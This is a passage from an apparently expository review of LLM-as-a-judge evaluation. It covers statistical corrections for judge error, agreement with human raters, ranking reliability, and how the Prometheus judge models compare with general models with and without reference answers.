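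A newer method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates. It measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the human one on the labelled sample, here 8 points, and subtracts that from the judge's pass rate on the new answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the formulas side by side. A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much weight the judge deserves:

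θ = Y + λ(p_new − p_lab)

Y is the share of labelled answers that people judged correct, and p_lab and p_new are the judge's pass rates on the labelled and the new answers. Setting λ to 1 gives the plain method, while setting it to 0 ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. The method uses the λ that gives the most precise estimate, so a bad judge has little effect on the estimate.

Each correction assumes that some property of the labelled sample also holds for the new data. The next table applies the error rates and the 8-point gap from the worked example to three sets of new answers.

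| New answers | True share correct | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the labelled sample | 80% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| From an agent that is right less often | 60% | 81% | 60% | 73% |
| Judge now fails more correct answers (sensitivity 0.75) | 80% | 72% | 34% | 64% |

In the middle row, the agent has changed but the judge behaves as before. Lee and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works in this case, while prediction-powered inference subtracts a gap that no longer applies. In the last row, the judge's error rates have changed, perhaps because the fares went up after people labelled the sample. The Rogan–Gladen figure is now 46 points too low, which makes it much less accurate than the uncorrected 72%. The correction divides by Youden's J (q₀ + q₁ − 1), so a J of 0.35 nearly triples any mismatch.

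A judge's error rates can differ between the models it scores, even when the judge and its prompt stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider constant rates a reasonable assumption in that case, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a counterexample. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but made the lead about three times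 too large.

Other evidence suggests that a judge's error rates vary with the answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge's pass-or-fail kappa with people was 0.60 on solutions written by humans and 0.40 on those written by models, though these figures come from only 30 and 15 solutions. The healthcare review cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking medical concepts, and 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. It is safer to have people label some answers from every agent being compared, and to repeat this when the questions or the facts behind them change. PPI++ can then be used without assuming that the judge has the same error rates for every agent. Fiedler also asks researchers to publish sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, so that readers can see whether using the same values for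 all models was defensible.

The correction works best when the judge is already accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers' points about a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, so J was 0.84 and the correction magnified errors by only a fifth. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and lists the assumption that they stay constant as one of its limitations.

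### How many human grades are enough?

Every figure from a labelled sample has sampling error. Researchers show this with a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that it contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. In the worked example, the sensitivity of 0.95 is based on 80 correct answers and is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The specificity of 0.40 is based on only 20 wrong answers, so the true value could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

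These errors carry over into the corrected pass rate. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of new answers, the standard formula would give 80% plus or minus 16 points. Counting only the 100 human labels gives 80% plus or minus 8 points, so using the judge with the standard formula doubles the margin of error. PPI++ reduces the margin to about 7 points, the same as adding 23 human labels would. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction whenever the labelled and new answers come from the same source.

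Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, none of the seven judges they tested would have beaten human labels alone after correction, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Their corrected intervals for six models on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. They calculate that about 200 labels can bring the width under 10 points, but the corrected accuracy in that example works out to zero, where the interval can extend in only one direction. Most users will probably need more labels.

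Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between judge and human grades. A judge is worth combining with human labels if this value is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the worked example has 84% agreement but a squared correlation of 0.19, so it falls just below the lower cutoff.

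Arawjo also warns against a common shortcut, in which researchers report good agreement with people on a small sample and then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores as if people had given them. In simulations, these tests often indicated a difference between systems when there was none. For many agreement statistics, the risk of this error was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a slight bias towards one system's style becomes statistically significant. Arawjo's software applies prediction-powered corrections to the usual tests and does not run with fewer than 15 human labels.

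Most prediction-powered methods also assume that researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). A team that keeps asking people to judge the closest contests breaks that assumption and needs a method designed for labels chosen this way.

To estimate the uncertainty in an agreement statistic, many researchers use the bootstrap. They redraw the labelled answers at random, with repeats allowed, thousands of times and measure how much the statistic varies. *M-GATE* uses 5,000 redraws. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100, where they tend to be unreliable. Such small samples are common, and they give imprecise estimates. For example, the *BenGER* judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's on the 15 model-written solutions, but by the usual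 formula the true value could be from about 0.2 to 0.87.

### How closely do people agree with each other?

A judge cannot be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other, and human agreement varies widely by task. On Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions, human markers agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, and the best judge's pi was 8 points below theirs. Nine computer science students who rated the readability of code had an alpha of only 0.23. A judge that agreed with individual raters at that level would be about as good as another student at rating readability, but useless for marking trivia.

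He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that the usual comparison with human agreement unfairly favors the judge. Researchers typically compare the judge with the median of all the human scores, but compare people with each other one by one. The median is an easier target because it smooths out individual quirks. He and colleagues instead hold out each person in turn and measure how well that person matches the median of the others. By this standard, the best judges from three earlier software-engineering studies all fell short of people overall. Three newer general models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

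Some studies have found that judge models outperform people on the answers that people disagree about most. He et al. attribute much of this to how researchers select those answers. Selecting answers whose human scores are far apart guarantees low agreement among the human raters, but the judge's scores play no part in the selection. When He et al. replaced the judge with a held-out human rater, that person also seemed to outperform the other raters on disputed code summaries.

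An overall figure can also hide how many of a benchmark's items people disagree on. On one set of commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code, six raters' scores were at least two points apart on nearly half of the items. It helps to report the judge's agreement separately for answers on which people agree and those on which they don't, because the judge's mistakes are harder to excuse when people are unanimous.

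### Single answers and rankings of systems

Someone choosing between agents may not need the judge to be right about each answer, as long as it ranks the better agent higher. Researchers therefore distinguish item-level agreement, on single answers, from system-level agreement, on how whole systems rank. They measure system-level agreement by averaging each system's grades and computing Kendall's tau or Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

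System-level agreement can be much higher, because random mistakes cancel out over many answers and a judge that is equally lenient to every system leaves the order unchanged. Among the weaker judges in Thakur and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66, and a rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference string had 0.64. But their rankings of the nine models had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, on a par with GPT-4 Turbo. In *BenGER*, swapping one judge for another moved the scores up or down but kept the systems in much the same order.

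This only works if the judge has the same error rates for every system. In the earlier example, the agents with true accuracies of 80% and 60% had pass rates of 88% and 81%, which ranked them correctly. If the weaker agent wrote more persuasively, so that the judge passed 80% of its wrong answers instead of 60%, its pass rate would be 89% and it would rank first. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found such a reversal in web search. Human assessors placed certain "oracle" rankings of search results above every ranking made by a language model, while the model judges placed them below.

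The most direct recent test suggests that judge models can't be assumed to rank systems well. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems, where each contest also had a human vote. They had predicted low agreement on single contests but a median tau above 0.8 for rankings, and the actual median was 0.67.

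| Judge | Kappa on single contests | Tau on the ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the judge put two pairs in the wrong order, and 0.17 means that it put 15 in the wrong order. The kappas somewhat understate agreement because the judges could declare a tie, while the study kept only human votes that picked a winner. The smaller Claude model matched the voters better than the larger ones did, which shows that its verdicts are closer to the voters' preferences, not that they are more correct.

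More verdicts helped only when the judge leaned the same way as people, because extra verdicts reduce noise but not bias. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the human favourite in 22 pairs, while eight pairs needed at least 50 human votes each. These judges' verdicts were less noisy than individual human votes. Opus did not reliably find the human favourite in eight pairs, and Luna did not in sixteen, at any sample size tested up to 100 verdicts.

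### Why agreement with GPT-4 is not enough

Many studies measure how well a judge agrees with a stronger model instead of with people. The comparison of merged and jointly trained Prometheus models, for example, used correlation with GPT-4's scores. This is a fair way to check whether a small judge has learned to copy a large one, but it is weak evidence that the judge agrees with people. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.9 with GPT-4's, and GPT-4's correlate at 0.6 with people's, the judge's correlation with people could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. A judge trained on GPT-4's output may also share its mistakes, which would raise the judge's correlation with GPT-4.

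Strong general models are not yet close to replacing human raters. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with human votes on about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers and found that the model and the voters picked the same winner 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Some of the disagreement between the model and the voters arises because the voters often disagree among themselves.

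Model judges can agree with one another without agreeing with human raters. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on magistrate-level legal tasks, four model judges ranked the systems almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper takes this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality. They may have been, but judges with the same preferences would produce the same figure. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 contests between answers. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

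Han and Kim's data show that a second judge model can add little. Haiku and Flash-Lite, from different companies, reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairs of systems, including the one they both got wrong. A second judge helped filter out Luna's mistakes, but it left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a user could not have known which of the three judges to distrust.

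## How closely do Prometheus's scores match people's, and do general models do better?

How well Prometheus agrees with people depends heavily on the answers it grades. In the study that introduced it, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, slightly above GPT-4's 0.882. On a larger set of answers from ordinary chatbots, the correlation was 0.449 for Prometheus, 0.555 for its successor and 0.679 for GPT-4. All scores were from 1 to 5, and the judges always had a reference answer.

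### Two human studies that disagree

Prometheus's correlation of 0.897 with people's scores comes from 45 answers, each with its own rubric. Kim and colleagues drew the answers at random from two sets of chat questions, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, and from the Feedback Bench, which they had made the same way as Prometheus's training data. Nine annotators, each paid $50 for at least three hours' work, scored each answer, then picked the better of two judges' comments on it and gave a reason for rejecting the other. Scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, had a correlation of only 0.392 with the annotators' scores. The sample is too small to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 matches people better, since the usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus and 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4.

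The sample also left out mathematics and coding, where Kim and colleagues say GPT-4 was still hard to beat. In one example from the paper's appendix, a model-written program was supposed to count how often one word occurs in a file, but a bug made it count every word. Prometheus called the program correct and efficient and gave it a 5. GPT-4 found the bug but still gave the program a 3.

The annotators preferred Prometheus's comments to GPT-4's about 59% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's comments mostly for being too general, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. But people can prefer a comment that is wrong. In one riddle, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right, so he must be facing south. GPT-4's comment gave this answer and Prometheus's gave west, yet the annotators marked down GPT-4's comment as too abstract.

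For the larger test, Kim and colleagues used the human scores in FLASK, which cover 2,000 answers from four chatbots under 12 general rubrics. They also used BiGGen Bench, which has 2,840 human scores and a separate rubric for each question.

| Judge, given a reference answer | Correlation with people on FLASK | On BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no judge training | 0.377 | 0.310 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, no judge training | 0.420 | 0.322 |
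| Prometheus (13B) | 0.449 | – |
| Auto-J (13B), another open judge model | 0.473 | – |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 0.555 | 0.472 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.450 | 0.252 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.573 | – |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 0.679 | 0.599 |

Kim and colleagues write that Prometheus 2 halved the gap between open judges and GPT-4, measuring from the first Prometheus's correlation of 0.449. Measured from Auto-J's 0.473, the gap shrank by 40%. On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 nearly matched Claude 3 Opus, a much more expensive general model. But small differences in this table mean little, because another table in the same paper lists GPT-3.5-Turbo's correlation on FLASK as 0.374 instead of 0.450, though both figures are for scoring with references.

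Prometheus had reference answers both times, so they can't explain its drop from 0.897 to 0.449. Sampling error can't explain it either, because 0.449 is far below the interval for the small study.

Part of the drop probably comes from the range of quality in the answers. GPT-4 wrote the Feedback Bench answers to deserve every score from 1 to 5 equally often, whereas answers from ordinary chatbots bunch together near the top. Correlation falls when the range narrows, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

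r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range, and u is the standard deviation of the narrower set of scores divided by that of the full set. If the FLASK scores were half as spread out (u = 0.5), GPT-4's correlation of 0.882 would fall to 0.68, almost exactly its FLASK result, but Prometheus's 0.897 would fall only to 0.71. A narrower range could therefore explain all of GPT-4's drop but only part of Prometheus's.

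The rest is probably due to unfamiliar material. Some of the 45 answers were generated the same way as the training data, but none of the FLASK answers were. Kim and colleagues also point out that their training questions are long and detailed, like one from a city planner with a traffic problem, while common test questions can be as short as a request to explain quantum mechanics. FLASK's general rubrics don't seem to be the main problem, because Prometheus 2 did even worse on BiGGen Bench, which has a custom rubric for every question, as Prometheus was designed to use. For answers from real systems, a correlation of 0.45 to 0.55 is a better estimate than 0.90.

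### Choosing the better of two answers

Kim and colleagues also compared Prometheus 2's pairwise choices with people's on three benchmarks, this time without reference answers. HHH Alignment has 221 pairs that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The other two have 3,360 and 1,392 pairs, and the table leaves out the pairs that people called a tie.

| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench | Auto-J Eval |
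|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, no judge training | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.5% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 94.6% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

The larger Prometheus 2 was 3 to 8 points behind GPT-4. Judge training helped it a lot on two of the benchmarks but hardly at all on MT Bench, where its base model scored 71.4% without that training. The smaller Prometheus 2 did worse on HHH Alignment than the first 7-billion-parameter Prometheus, which scored 80.1% in 2023 by grading each answer separately.

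One advantage of Prometheus 2 over the general models is that its accuracy changes less between comparing two answers directly and scoring each one separately. Kim and colleagues had each judge score the two answers separately and checked whether the human favourite got the higher score. On Auto-J Eval, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.1% with direct comparison to 54.3% with separate scoring, while the larger Prometheus 2 fell only from 80.0% to 66.5%. GPT-4 probably gave many pairs the same score, which counted as a miss. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-4 still beat Prometheus 2 at separate scoring, by 2 and 6 points.

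### Grading the same answer twice

A judge that gives the same answer different scores can't closely match anyone's scores. Kim and colleagues ran each judge three times on three benchmarks and computed Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means the scores were identical across runs. Both 7-billion-parameter Prometheus models had alphas of about 0.53 to 0.60. The larger Prometheus 2 had 0.64 to 0.79, GPT-4 had 0.74 to 0.84, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.83 to 0.90.

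Judge training improved consistency only slightly. Without it, Mistral-7B's consistency was 0.44 to 0.59, not far below that of the Prometheus 2 model built on it, so Kim and colleagues recommend starting from a large base model.

A cheaper remedy is to grade each answer several times and average the scores. If the runs differ only by random noise, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the consistency of an average of k runs:

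αₖ = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Averaging each small Prometheus model's scores over three runs would raise alpha to about 0.77 to 0.82, roughly that of a single GPT-4 run. Averaging reduces random variation between runs but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

Choices between two answers were more stable. If a judge picks B over A and C over B, it should also pick C over A. The small Prometheus 2 did so 97.6% of the time, compared with 95.7% for GPT-4, though the test used material from the process used to build Prometheus.

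### Prometheus in other researchers' projects

Researchers at Stanford used Prometheus 2 in a setting close to grading agents. *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes their system, Co-STORM, in which several agents search the web and discuss a topic while the user watches or joins in. Co-STORM then writes a report with citations. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 to score both the reports and the individual turns of the discussion.

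The researchers checked the judge by sampling 50 of the scores it gave to turns, ten for each of five qualities, and having two people grade the same turns.

| Quality | Correlation with the average human score |
|---|---|
| Matches the intended purpose of the turn | 0.55 |
| Avoids repetition | 0.50 |
| Consistency | 0.50 |
| Engagement | 0.34 |
| Novelty | 0.32 |

Jiang and colleagues report that every correlation except the one for novelty is statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with ten turns per quality, because a correlation from ten points must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. Getting the published p-value for engagement would take about 50 points. Either the tests used more grades than the paper describes or the p-values are wrong. With ten points, even the correlation of 0.55 is compatible with a true correlation from slightly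 below zero to 0.88.

The judge did better at comparing whole systems. It gave Co-STORM's reports higher average scores than an ordinary search-based chatbot's for relevance, breadth, depth and novelty. Nine volunteers who tried both systems also rated Co-STORM higher on all four. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't much evidence because it covers only one pair of systems.

The judge also saw only part of each report because its input was limited. The researchers removed the lists of sources and cut the text to under 2,000 words, so the scores can't reflect the text after the cut or whether the citations supported the report.

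A second project tested the first Prometheus on questions from a company's employees. Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs*, built a human-resources chatbot for the software company SAP. They tried three models as the chatbot: GPT-4, ChatGPT and LongT5, a small model that they had fine-tuned on the company's own questions and answers. One expert from the company graded 100 answers for readability, relevance, truthfulness and usability. Prometheus graded 60, and G-Eval, a method for prompting a general model to grade by written steps, graded 100. These are the average scores for truthfulness:

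| Chatbot | Expert | G-Eval | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.41 | 4.80 | 3.75 |
| ChatGPT | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.20 |
| LongT5 | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.32 |

Prometheus gave lower scores than the expert and ranked LongT5 above ChatGPT, reversing the expert's order. It also reversed them for readability, whereas G-Eval ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the expert on all four qualities. Across the twelve average scores, one for each chatbot on each quality, Prometheus differed from the expert by 0.65 points on average and G-Eval by 0.42. Prometheus was closer to the expert on usability, where G-Eval's scores were much too high.

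Afzal and colleagues conclude that both methods come very close to human evaluation on average, but correlations with the expert on single answers were low, so the company couldn't rely on either method to identify bad answers. Both handled unfamiliar company terms poorly. The comparison also has weaknesses, since it relies on one expert and the judges graded different numbers of answers. The researchers describe both methods as reference-free, yet their printed prompts include a reference answer and an instruction to treat it as perfect. Their rubric for Prometheus was also vague, with a 4 defined only as "Good correlation with the criteria description". Prometheus might have done better with a rubric that described a readable answer.

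### Do trained judges become narrow classifiers?

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. Such a classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories using patterns from its training data and can't adapt to new kinds of input or new instructions. They tested the first Prometheus and three other open judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J, on one another's test sets and several other benchmarks. The table compares Prometheus with the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

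| Test | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers from Prometheus's own recipe, new rubrics (correlation) | 0.869 | 0.743 |
| Choosing between two answers, PandaLM test | 29.0% | 75.8% |
| The same, scoring each answer separately | 45.3% | – |
| Judging conversations of several turns | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Choosing between two answers when the worse one looks better, LLMBar (four sets) | 17–33% | 64–77% |
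| Spotting invented facts in answers to questions | 47.9% | 72.5% |
| Spotting toxic messages | 77.1% | 94.5% |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on the first test and lost on all the others. The PandaLM result is the least surprising, because the first Prometheus was trained only to score single answers. The other three judges had similar trouble outside their best format.

In the LLMBar pairs, one answer follows the user's instruction and the other merely looks better. If the traveller asked for a one-line recommendation, the correct answer might be "Buy the regional pass", while the other might be a polished comparison that recommends nothing. All four trained judges did worse than guessing on these pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on surface qualities such as length and fluency. Some of Prometheus's errors may instead come from the unfamiliar format, since it got only 53%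 right even on LLMBar's ordinary pairs.

Huang and colleagues tested Prometheus with prompts that asked about factual errors or toxicity, then repeated the tests with its original general prompt. Prometheus did slightly better with the general prompt on all four tests, for example 48.9% instead of 47.9% on answers to questions. This is the most damaging result for Prometheus, because a judge that had understood the specific criterion should have done worse without it.

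The trained judges also gained little from changes to the prompt. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both kept to their old output format. Adding a few worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68% to 41%. Among general models, either technique raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points, but worked examples lowered GPT-4's by 11 points.

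Huang and colleagues based the classifier claim on a further experiment, in which they used each judge's training data to train three new models. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which wrote out its judgement. The second was Vicuna with its text output replaced by a layer that returns only a category or a number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the size that reads text but does not write it. On new rubrics from the Prometheus test set, the three had correlations of 0.815, 0.831 and 0.813 with the correct scores, so the ability to write comments and reason in words added almost nothing. All three did better than GPT-4, which had a correlation of 0.743. Their predictions also had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

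This is good evidence that a small classifier can pass Prometheus's test, but weaker evidence that Prometheus is only a classifier, because two models can agree on familiar answers and differ on new ones. The tests on other benchmarks address that question more directly, and they show that Prometheus judges well only on a narrow range of tasks.

### Passing the hard cases to a stronger model

Huang and colleagues don't recommend giving up on trained judges. They propose CascadedEval, in which the trained judge grades everything and a stronger general model regrades the cases where the judge was least confident. To measure confidence, they start from the judge's average entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens:

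H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

T is the number of tokens in the judge's output, and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. If nearly all the probability goes to one token at each position, the entropy H is close to zero and the judge is confident. The researchers then subtract the entropy of the base model, as it was before judge training. A text may be easy for any language model to predict, so the subtraction is meant to isolate the confidence that comes from training on grading.

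The experiment used JudgeLM and Auto-J, not Prometheus, and sent GPT-4 the half of the cases where the judge was less confident. This raised JudgeLM's average accuracy on four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, at half the cost of using GPT-4 for every case. GPT-4 alone scored 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so choosing by confidence added roughly 3 points. One of the four tests treats GPT-4's own verdicts as the correct answers, which favours any method that uses GPT-4.

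The method won't catch wrong scores that the judge gives with high confidence. It also saves less money than it did in 2024, because some general models now grade a thousand answers for well under a dollar. It makes the most sense when the stronger grader is expensive, such as a leading general model or a person.

### How later judges answer the criticism

Prometheus 2 addresses part of this criticism. It was trained both to score answers and to choose between two of them, and the larger version agreed with people on 72% to 86% of pairs. The format failure in Huang and colleagues' tests therefore came from the training data and doesn't affect every trained judge.

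There is also evidence that judge training carries over to new material. On FLASK, training raised Mistral-7B's correlation with people from 0.377 to 0.545 and Mixtral-8x7B's from 0.420 to 0.555. The gains on BiGGen Bench were about as large. If training had only fitted the models to GPT-4's invented answers, their agreement with people about other models' answers should not have risen. But some of the gain may come from learning to use a reference answer, which helps only when one is available.

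Evidence is mixed on whether Prometheus uses the rubric it is given. In 2023, Kim and colleagues trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus without rubrics. On questions written for new rubrics, its correlation with the target scores was 0.745, compared with 0.847 for the normal version. So Prometheus does use the rubric when the material resembles its training data, but it apparently did not do so on the toxic messages and invented facts in Huang and colleagues' tests.

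The later judges R3, J1 and M-Prometheus used more varied data, reinforcement learning or newer base models. These changes address causes that Huang and colleagues identified, but each judge still needs to be tested on material unlike its training data.

### Small general models as judges

Small general models were improving at the same time as judge models. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open general models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges, none of them trained for grading. Two other models answered questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and the answering model's reasoning, and classified the model's answer as right or wrong. A program determined the true verdict by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one.

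Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, judged 89.55% of 64,824 cases correctly. Phi-4-mini reached 88.22% with only 3.8 billion parameters. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automatic grading doesn't need a large closed model.

This figure is not comparable with Prometheus's agreement with people. The judge was given the correct answer, and most questions had a single right answer, so the task was closer to checking than to grading. On some of the benchmarks, most answers were also right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program that marked every answer correct would have scored 89%. The best judges scored 92% to 97% on the mathematics benchmarks but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

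Most of the judges did at least as well in mathematics when they gave a quick verdict as when they reasoned first, but reasoning helped on general questions. Reasoning first raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. Majority votes among three judges barely helped. The best trio scored only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, because the strongest judges tended to make the same mistakes.

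The same judges also scored open-ended text from 1 to 5, which is closer to what Prometheus does. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries with human scores, Phi-4 again came first, but its Spearman correlation with people was only 0.52. The larger Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.50 on FLASK. The answers and rubrics differ, so these figures don't show which judge is better, but a small general model can evidently reach similar agreement without judge training. The judges were better at grading coherence than fluency.

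On 80 MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4 fell to ninth place. Its scores had a correlation of 0.21 with those of two much larger models, which were used instead of human scores. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length before answering, came first with 0.57, though it was slightly worse than Phi-4 at the right-or-wrong task. A ranking based on questions with one right answer is therefore an unreliable way to choose a judge for open-ended answers.

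General models also respond to their instructions, which is an advantage over the judges that Huang and colleagues tested, but some instructions can make them less accurate. Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient, strict or concerned mainly with safety, among other instructions. When told to be lenient, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 87% to 77% because it began to accept wrong answers. Phi-4's accuracy varied by only about half a point across six such instructions when it gave quick verdicts. A user who writes a custom rubric for a weaker general model should check that the rubric's tone doesn't change the verdicts.

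### What a specialised judge is still good for

Even in 2024, general models matched people's judgments more closely than Prometheus did. GPT-4 beat Prometheus 2 on both sets of human scores and on all three pairwise benchmarks. Current general models are much stronger overall, but the Chatbot Arena results show that a stronger model does not always match human votes better. Laddha and colleagues did not run Prometheus or any large closed model, so their results don't show how a specialised judge compares with today's best general models.

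Capable open general models are now available, so several of the original reasons for training a judge no longer apply. These models also follow the required format. In *SLMJURY*, the best small judges gave a readable verdict more than 99.8% of the time.

The best remaining case for training a judge is a narrow task with many graded examples. A company with 20,000 customer-service replies scored by its own staff could train a judge on them and use it to score similar replies. Huang and colleagues' own results support this, since even DeBERTa beat GPT-4 on material that matched its training data. It is no great drawback there that the judge is a task-specific classifier, and a model of DeBERTa's size costs very little to run. The company would have to retrain the judge when its products or grading rules changed.

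Another reason to use Prometheus is to compare new results with older ones. Jiang and colleagues used it, as an earlier project from the same group had, and changing the judge would have made the two sets of scores hard to compare. A released judge model also comes with a fixed prompt and published tests, which saves a small team some work. Prometheus also writes specific, critical comments, which can help a developer find faults in a draft even when the score is off by a point.

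For a new project with custom rubrics and few human grades, a current general model is usually the better first choice. A team that is unsure can test both kinds of judge with its own rubric on about a hundred answers that people have graded, and keep the one that agrees more closely with the human grades.

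## How much accuracy is lost without a reference answer?

How much accuracy a judge model loses without a reference answer depends mostly on whether it could have answered the question itself. On general chatbot questions, removing the reference lowered the correlation with human scores by about 0.05 for GPT-4 and by up to 0.14 for the larger of the two Prometheus 2 models. On finance, mathematics and reasoning questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.21 without a reference and 0.67 with one written by a person.

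Kim and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper why accuracy falls without a reference. A judge with neither a rubric nor a reference has to decide what matters in an answer, work out what the answer should be, and then compare the response with that. With a rubric to define what matters and a reference to supply the answer, the judge only has to make the comparison.

When a judge has to work out the answer itself, its mistakes carry over into its grades. For example, a judge that wrongly treats seat reservations as included in rail passes will mark down every agent that adds the €30 in reservation fees and pass every agent that leaves them out.

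An average can hide this problem. If k is the share of questions the judge can answer, and a₁ and a₀ are its grading accuracy on the questions it can and can't answer, its overall accuracy is

A = k·a₁ + (1 − k)·a₀

Suppose a judge grades 90% of responses correctly when it can answer the question itself (a₁) and 60% when it can't (a₀). On an easy test where it can answer 90% of the questions, it grades 87% of responses correctly. On a hard test where it can answer only 30%, it grades 69% correctly. Good results on easy questions are therefore weak evidence of how well the same judge will do on the harder questions that people give to agents.

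### Training a judge without references

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested how much reference answers help by training a second 7-billion-parameter Prometheus on the same data without them. The table shows correlations with GPT-4's scores, not human scores.

| Test | Normal Prometheus | Trained without references | Base model, no judge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench, rubrics seen in training | 0.860 | 0.642 | 0.485 |
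| Feedback Bench, new rubrics | 0.847 | 0.626 | 0.463 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.457 | 0.349 | 0.175 |

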